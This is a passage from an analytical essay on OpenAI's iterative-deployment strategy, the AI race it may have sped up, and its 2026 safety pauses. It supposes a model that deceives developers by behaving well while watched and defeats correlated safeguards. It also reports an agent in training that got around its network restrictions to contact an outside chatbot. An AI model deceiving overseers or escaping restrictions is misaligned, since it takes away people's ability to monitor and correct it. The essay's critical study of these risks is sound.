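OpenAI uses "deployment" for both a monitored trial among its own staff and a public release. In a trial, a few people who know the model well can watch it and stop it. After a public release, OpenAI depends on reports and aggregate statistics, and any fault reaches far more people before the company can react. The success of the paused model is good evidence for monitored trials, but it doesn't establish that public release is safe.

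Mass release can still reveal things that a trial can't, above all rare failures. If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of finding it. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, the fault will appear about 500 times. The company can then find it, but hundreds of people will already have encountered it. Widening access in stages would reduce that number, as long as someone recognised an early case. The sycophantic update's fault, by contrast, was common enough for a small trial to catch with the right measurements.

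Public release is also the only way for ordinary people to get used to AI by using it. But governments won't necessarily use the time that gradual release gives them. Almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, US policymakers were still debating whether regulation was needed to keep AI under human control. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that Altman thought the industry could manage safety itself. The safety pact that AI companies signed with the Trump administration soon afterwards was voluntary. ChatGPT probably made the debate start earlier, but a debate is less than the regulation OpenAI said gradual release would allow.

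### Will the lessons hold for stronger systems?

In his 2025 reply to OpenAI, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that releasing models step by step was helpful for the time being, given proper precautions. He regards it as mainly a business strategy that the safety case currently happens to support. He disagrees with OpenAI about what comes later, because he expects "phase changes", points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. He thinks a new capability could easily both make a safety method fail and make that failure more dangerous.

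The obvious worry is a model that can deceive its developers. It might behave well throughout a trial because it knew people were watching, and the trial would then wrongly make them more confident. If it could also escape their control, they might have no chance to withdraw it and try again. Zvi finds it strange to respond to serious uncertainty about such a release by going ahead with it.

Zvi has a similar objection to OpenAI's reliance on several layers of safeguards. If four layers each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, one action in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all fail on the same actions, one in ten does. Zvi expects a very capable model's successes at getting past safeguards to be highly correlated, because the skills that defeat one mostly help it defeat the others. He would count the extra layers as perhaps one more chance to catch a failure, rather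 than four.

OpenAI had conceded part of this in the document he was answering. It wrote that it was cautious about assuming "alignment by default", and that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If the risks became unacceptable, it said, it might test a model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI had also promised to change course significantly if the harms of deployment, including an unsafe race, outweighed the benefits.

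These are sensible answers, and they bring OpenAI close to Zvi's view that a developer should use iterative deployment partly "to figure out when to stop". But neither essay says how much risk would be too much. The fallback also relies on secure settings, and OpenAI's were not secure in July 2026.

Altman has since distinguished harms that society should tolerate from those it should not. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reports that Altman would accept some misuse, scams and hacks because he thinks the benefits far outweigh them. He excluded "catastrophic risks", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. Trial and error can work for harms that people can recover from, but a developer relying on it has to know before each release that nothing worse is likely, and experience with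 weaker models may not show this.

The pace of development makes this harder. After the break-in, OpenAI said the main lesson was that safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". About six weeks later, Altman told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". The late-May warning signs had taken almost eight weeks to lead to a full investigation, and a delay that long becomes riskier as models improve faster.

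### Altman's defence at DealBook

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Altman defended the approach by describing the break-ins as lessons from reality. He also said that OpenAI had to balance safety against continued progress and could not please everyone, according to 凤凰网's summary of the newspaper's report. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it was bringing in independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research to assess its models.

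He has a point about learning from real use, since neither the sycophantic update nor the long-running model behaved as OpenAI expected from its tests. But a monitored trial also shows how a model behaves in real use, and it puts fewer people at risk. Hugging Face had also never agreed to be part of OpenAI's learning process.

In the same session, Altman also said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted" and that it was bad for AI companies to race each other "in the fog of war", Katz (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

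## Did the strategy speed up the race, and does the safety argument excuse it?

Critics say that ChatGPT's release made competitors speed up, that OpenAI foresaw this, and that it shaped its safety argument afterwards to justify what it already wanted to do. There is good evidence that ChatGPT made competitors hurry. OpenAI had worried about a race for years, though it doesn't seem to have expected ChatGPT to start one. It is harder to tell whether the safety argument was a rationalization. OpenAI was arguing for gradual release before ChatGPT existed, but it published its case for reaching AGI sooner only after the launch, and that case fits poorly with what the company did next.

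### How competitors reacted

Three weeks after the launch, on 21 December 2022, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, had moved teams onto AI products. A month later, Grant reported that Google planned to show more than 20 new products in 2023 and had a fast track for approving them, called the "green lane".

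On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, although the two companies had been negotiating since before ChatGPT's release. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February. The next day Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine built on an OpenAI model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

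Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, and explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Private investment in generative AI also rose, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, according to Stanford's AI Index.

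In *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner linked ChatGPT's launch to lower safety standards. They noted that ChatGPT ran on a model OpenAI's customers were already using, which was presumably why OpenAI did not publish detailed safety tests for it. Even so, they wrote that the launch created urgency inside large technology companies, which tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. They cited Google's green lane as an example and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the criticism came from someone unusually close to the company. However, it probably relies on the same press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

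OpenAI's defenders reply, correctly, that rivals were already building such models. Google had presented its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021, and DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT's release. But neither company had made its chatbot generally available. ChatGPT made them more willing to release what they had, and led investors to put more money into the next models.

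No one knows how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in March 2023 that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and he blamed the shift on OpenAI's research as well as its products.

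Another defence is that the strategy sped up the race but also drew public attention to AI. Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November, and European legislators wrote duties for makers of general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. Some of this would surely have come later without ChatGPT. But the earlier scrutiny is a gain only if the strategy brought protection forward by more than it brought danger forward, and the US lost some of what it had gained when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025.

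### Did RLHF itself speed things up?

Some alignment researchers believed that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human preferences and had since left OpenAI, responded in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He estimated that RLHF's effect on the speed of progress was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable to them. He added that safety researchers were a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed up its progress.

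He added that avoiding RLHF would have created its own overhang. People would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt once they noticed. He also thought that more advanced alignment methods would need RLHF as a building block.

InstructGPT partly supports Christiano. Contractors preferred the supervised model, trained only on demonstrations, to GPT-3, though they preferred the RLHF model to both. Christiano was defending his own work, and his estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but his reasoning is plausible.

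But it doesn't clear OpenAI of the charge about ChatGPT. If a chatbot trained purely by imitation would have caused the same excitement, the decision to release ChatGPT matters more relative to the training method.

### What OpenAI foresaw

OpenAI already warned in its 2018 Charter of a competitive race to AGI without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project.

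OpenAI had foreseen races in general, but demand for ChatGPT surprised its staff, so they probably didn't predict the reaction it provoked. They were thinking about rivals, though. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (New York Times, February 2023), Kevin Roose reported that employees learned in mid-November that they were to release a chatbot quickly. According to his sources, some leaders feared that a competitor would release one before GPT-4 was ready, and they also thought feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one.

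By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI was studying whether its own launches could speed up the race. The system card, the safety document it published with the model, has a section on "acceleration risk", the risk that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changes to the launch, such as different timing, publicity or ways of selling access, would affect concrete indicators of this risk.

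The forecasters predicted that OpenAI could reduce acceleration by delaying GPT-4 another six months and by publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI commented that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has limits, especially when people can easily try a new ability. It didn't name a product, but the description fits ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced as a research preview.

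OpenAI spent eight months on safety work before the launch, partly because of acceleration risk, but did not wait another six months. That decision may have been reasonable, since the system card gives no figures for how much the extra delay would have helped and OpenAI called its forecasting experimental. However, from March 2023 onwards OpenAI couldn't claim to have overlooked the effect on competitors.

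### Would reaching AGI sooner be safer?

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI wrote that AGI could come soon or late, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. It said many of its people thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and seemed likely to slow the takeoff by leaving less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

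Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the chips available for it. A discovery that made larger runs worthwhile would then allow a 100-fold jump in size almost at once. If the largest run already uses half the chips, the biggest possible jump is 2-fold. So if the supply of chips grows at a fixed rate, using them as they arrive makes a sudden jump less likely.

The supply isn't fixed, because successful products pay for more chips. Suppose the world's stock doubles every year and AGI arrives in ten years. The stock will then be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times today's. Now suppose a boom makes the stock triple every year and AGI arrives in seven. The stock will be $3^7 = 2{,}187$ times today's. AGI comes three years sooner and finds more than twice as much hardware waiting. (These growth rates are only for illustration.)

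Chips that are busy during a boom can still count as an overhang, because their owners can switch them to other work quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for safety reasons in August 2026. Within a week, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop, so total use fell by about 2%. OpenAI could presumably move chips to a new model just as quickly.

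OpenAI also sought more hardware. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. In his 2026 essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI began seeking much more compute around 2017 because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier of research and to influence what AGI does. That may be a good reason, but it is unrelated to reducing an overhang.

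Even without spare chips, a takeoff could be fast if AI speeds up its own development, as OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2023 essay. Pachocki now writes that OpenAI focuses its research on such self-improvement, again because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't think greatly accelerating research is the right choice for the field as a whole. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers before June 2026, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, so the takeoff isn't runaway, but it isn't clearly slow.

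The claim about coordination has held up no better, because ChatGPT's release encouraged others to join the race. A small group of leading companies can probably reach an agreement more easily than a large one, so it might help if AGI came before many others joined. In May 2023, three months after the essay, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", partly because the number of actors building it was rising rapidly, an increase that OpenAI had helped to cause.

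### Was the argument a rationalization?

Scott Alexander compared the essay to a fine statement on climate change from an oil company that has consulted environmentalists and uses the right phrases. The company promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps drilling in the meantime. He complained that OpenAI was using up the time alignment researchers had to work while promising to be careful later. One researcher told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

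One of his readers objected that oil does harm when people burn it, whereas OpenAI's models had not yet endangered anyone's survival. On that view, OpenAI could consistently carry on as usual now and be cautious later. This is a fair defence of the models themselves, but it doesn't answer a complaint about lost time, because a harmless product can still speed up the arrival of a dangerous one.

On a forum for alignment researchers, another reader wrote that he would not be surprised if the argument about timelines were a "post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway, and that the profit motive made him more suspicious. He had some sympathy for learning from real-world experience, and had once changed his mind about whether short timelines might help coordination. But he thought short timelines would help only a company that was seriously trying to coordinate, and that ChatGPT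 had made coordination harder.

When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He wanted far more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and alignment. His statement supports the view that products were crowding out safety work by 2024, but it provides little evidence about why OpenAI launched ChatGPT or whether its leaders believed what they wrote about overhang.

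OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published its general case for learning from deployment in March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so it did not invent that case to justify ChatGPT. The overhang argument is more open to that charge, because OpenAI published it three months after ChatGPT and one month after Microsoft's investment, and did not apply it to its own purchases of chips. OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2 also retold the company's history in a way that favoured releasing models. Nolan reported that Brundage disputed that account.

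The argument that unused chips make a takeoff faster serves OpenAI's interests, but that doesn't make it wrong or change the arithmetic above. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take OpenAI's word, for example when it judges from unpublished tests that a model is safe enough to release. Because delay costs the company money, readers have reason to ask for outside checks in such cases.

### When a rival is less careful

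OpenAI's safety policy now takes competitors' conduct into account. The policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out how the company handles capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

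One clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system above either threshold there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's shorter public wording, that it "may adjust our requirements", which omits these conditions.

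The conditions do limit OpenAI, but they are weaker when the rival is less careful. If a careless company has already made a dangerous capability widely available, a second source adds less risk, so OpenAI can more easily conclude that relaxing its rules changes little. Being more protective than the least careful developer may not take much either. The clause does address a real problem, since customers who leave for an unsafe product are no safer, and Leike had warned about this kind of competition. But it also lets OpenAI relax its rules in response to a rival, which is what people worried about races fear most, though OpenAI says it included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

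### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI promised in 2023 to change course if the harms of deployment outweighed the benefits. In August 2026 it slowed down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. The largest planned run remained on hold, and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its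 research.

So the promise to slow down had some effect. But the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, and some Astra training continued under the new security rules. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after its warning. It may have met its own standard in that time, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

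Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival did not, which counts against the cruder view that it will always put the race first. But OpenAI also had other reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman raised a voluntary pause with other companies in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Anyone who discounts the 2023 argument because it suited OpenAI has the same reason to be suspicious of the pauses.

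A second pause came after an agent in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September and contacted a public chatbot outside OpenAI. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest generation of models, and said it would not restart the run in question. ChatGPT and the API kept running as usual.

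The decision that best fits the 2023 promise came at the end of that month, because it concerned a release. OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model had been due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI gave up a finished product that it could have sold, though it did not do so to calm the race. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests can now stop a launch, but not that they would have done so in 2022 or 2023, when it had much weaker models and fewer tests.

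Pachocki's essay, published three days after Astra's release, came closer to the critics' concern. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. He thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defences against other AI, but he warned against making that an excuse for recklessness.

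OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that if OpenAI could not meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth, the standards should come first. He still held that safety allows progress to go further. But he was now planning for a conflict between the two, which is hard to reconcile with calling the distinction a false dichotomy. He also backed mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support.

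OpenAI had always left room for a slowdown, so none of this was a complete reversal, but its view of how soon one might be needed had changed. The 2023 essay had said that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Before the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had also raised the possibility of slowing the whole field. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI wanted an international body able to slow frontier development when necessary.

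On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

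That remark is the closest OpenAI has come to saying that the race punishes caution. The same proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, praises commercial competition for driving progress and giving people choice, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It does not discuss whether ChatGPT had made the competition fiercer.

Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Four years to the day after ChatGPT's launch, the two leading rivals were each willing to accept some delay. This is poor evidence that shorter timelines had made agreement easier, though OpenAI could take it as support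 for its view that coordination is possible near the critical moment. Neither delay depended on the other, and Amodei presented his as a precaution his company had chosen for itself.
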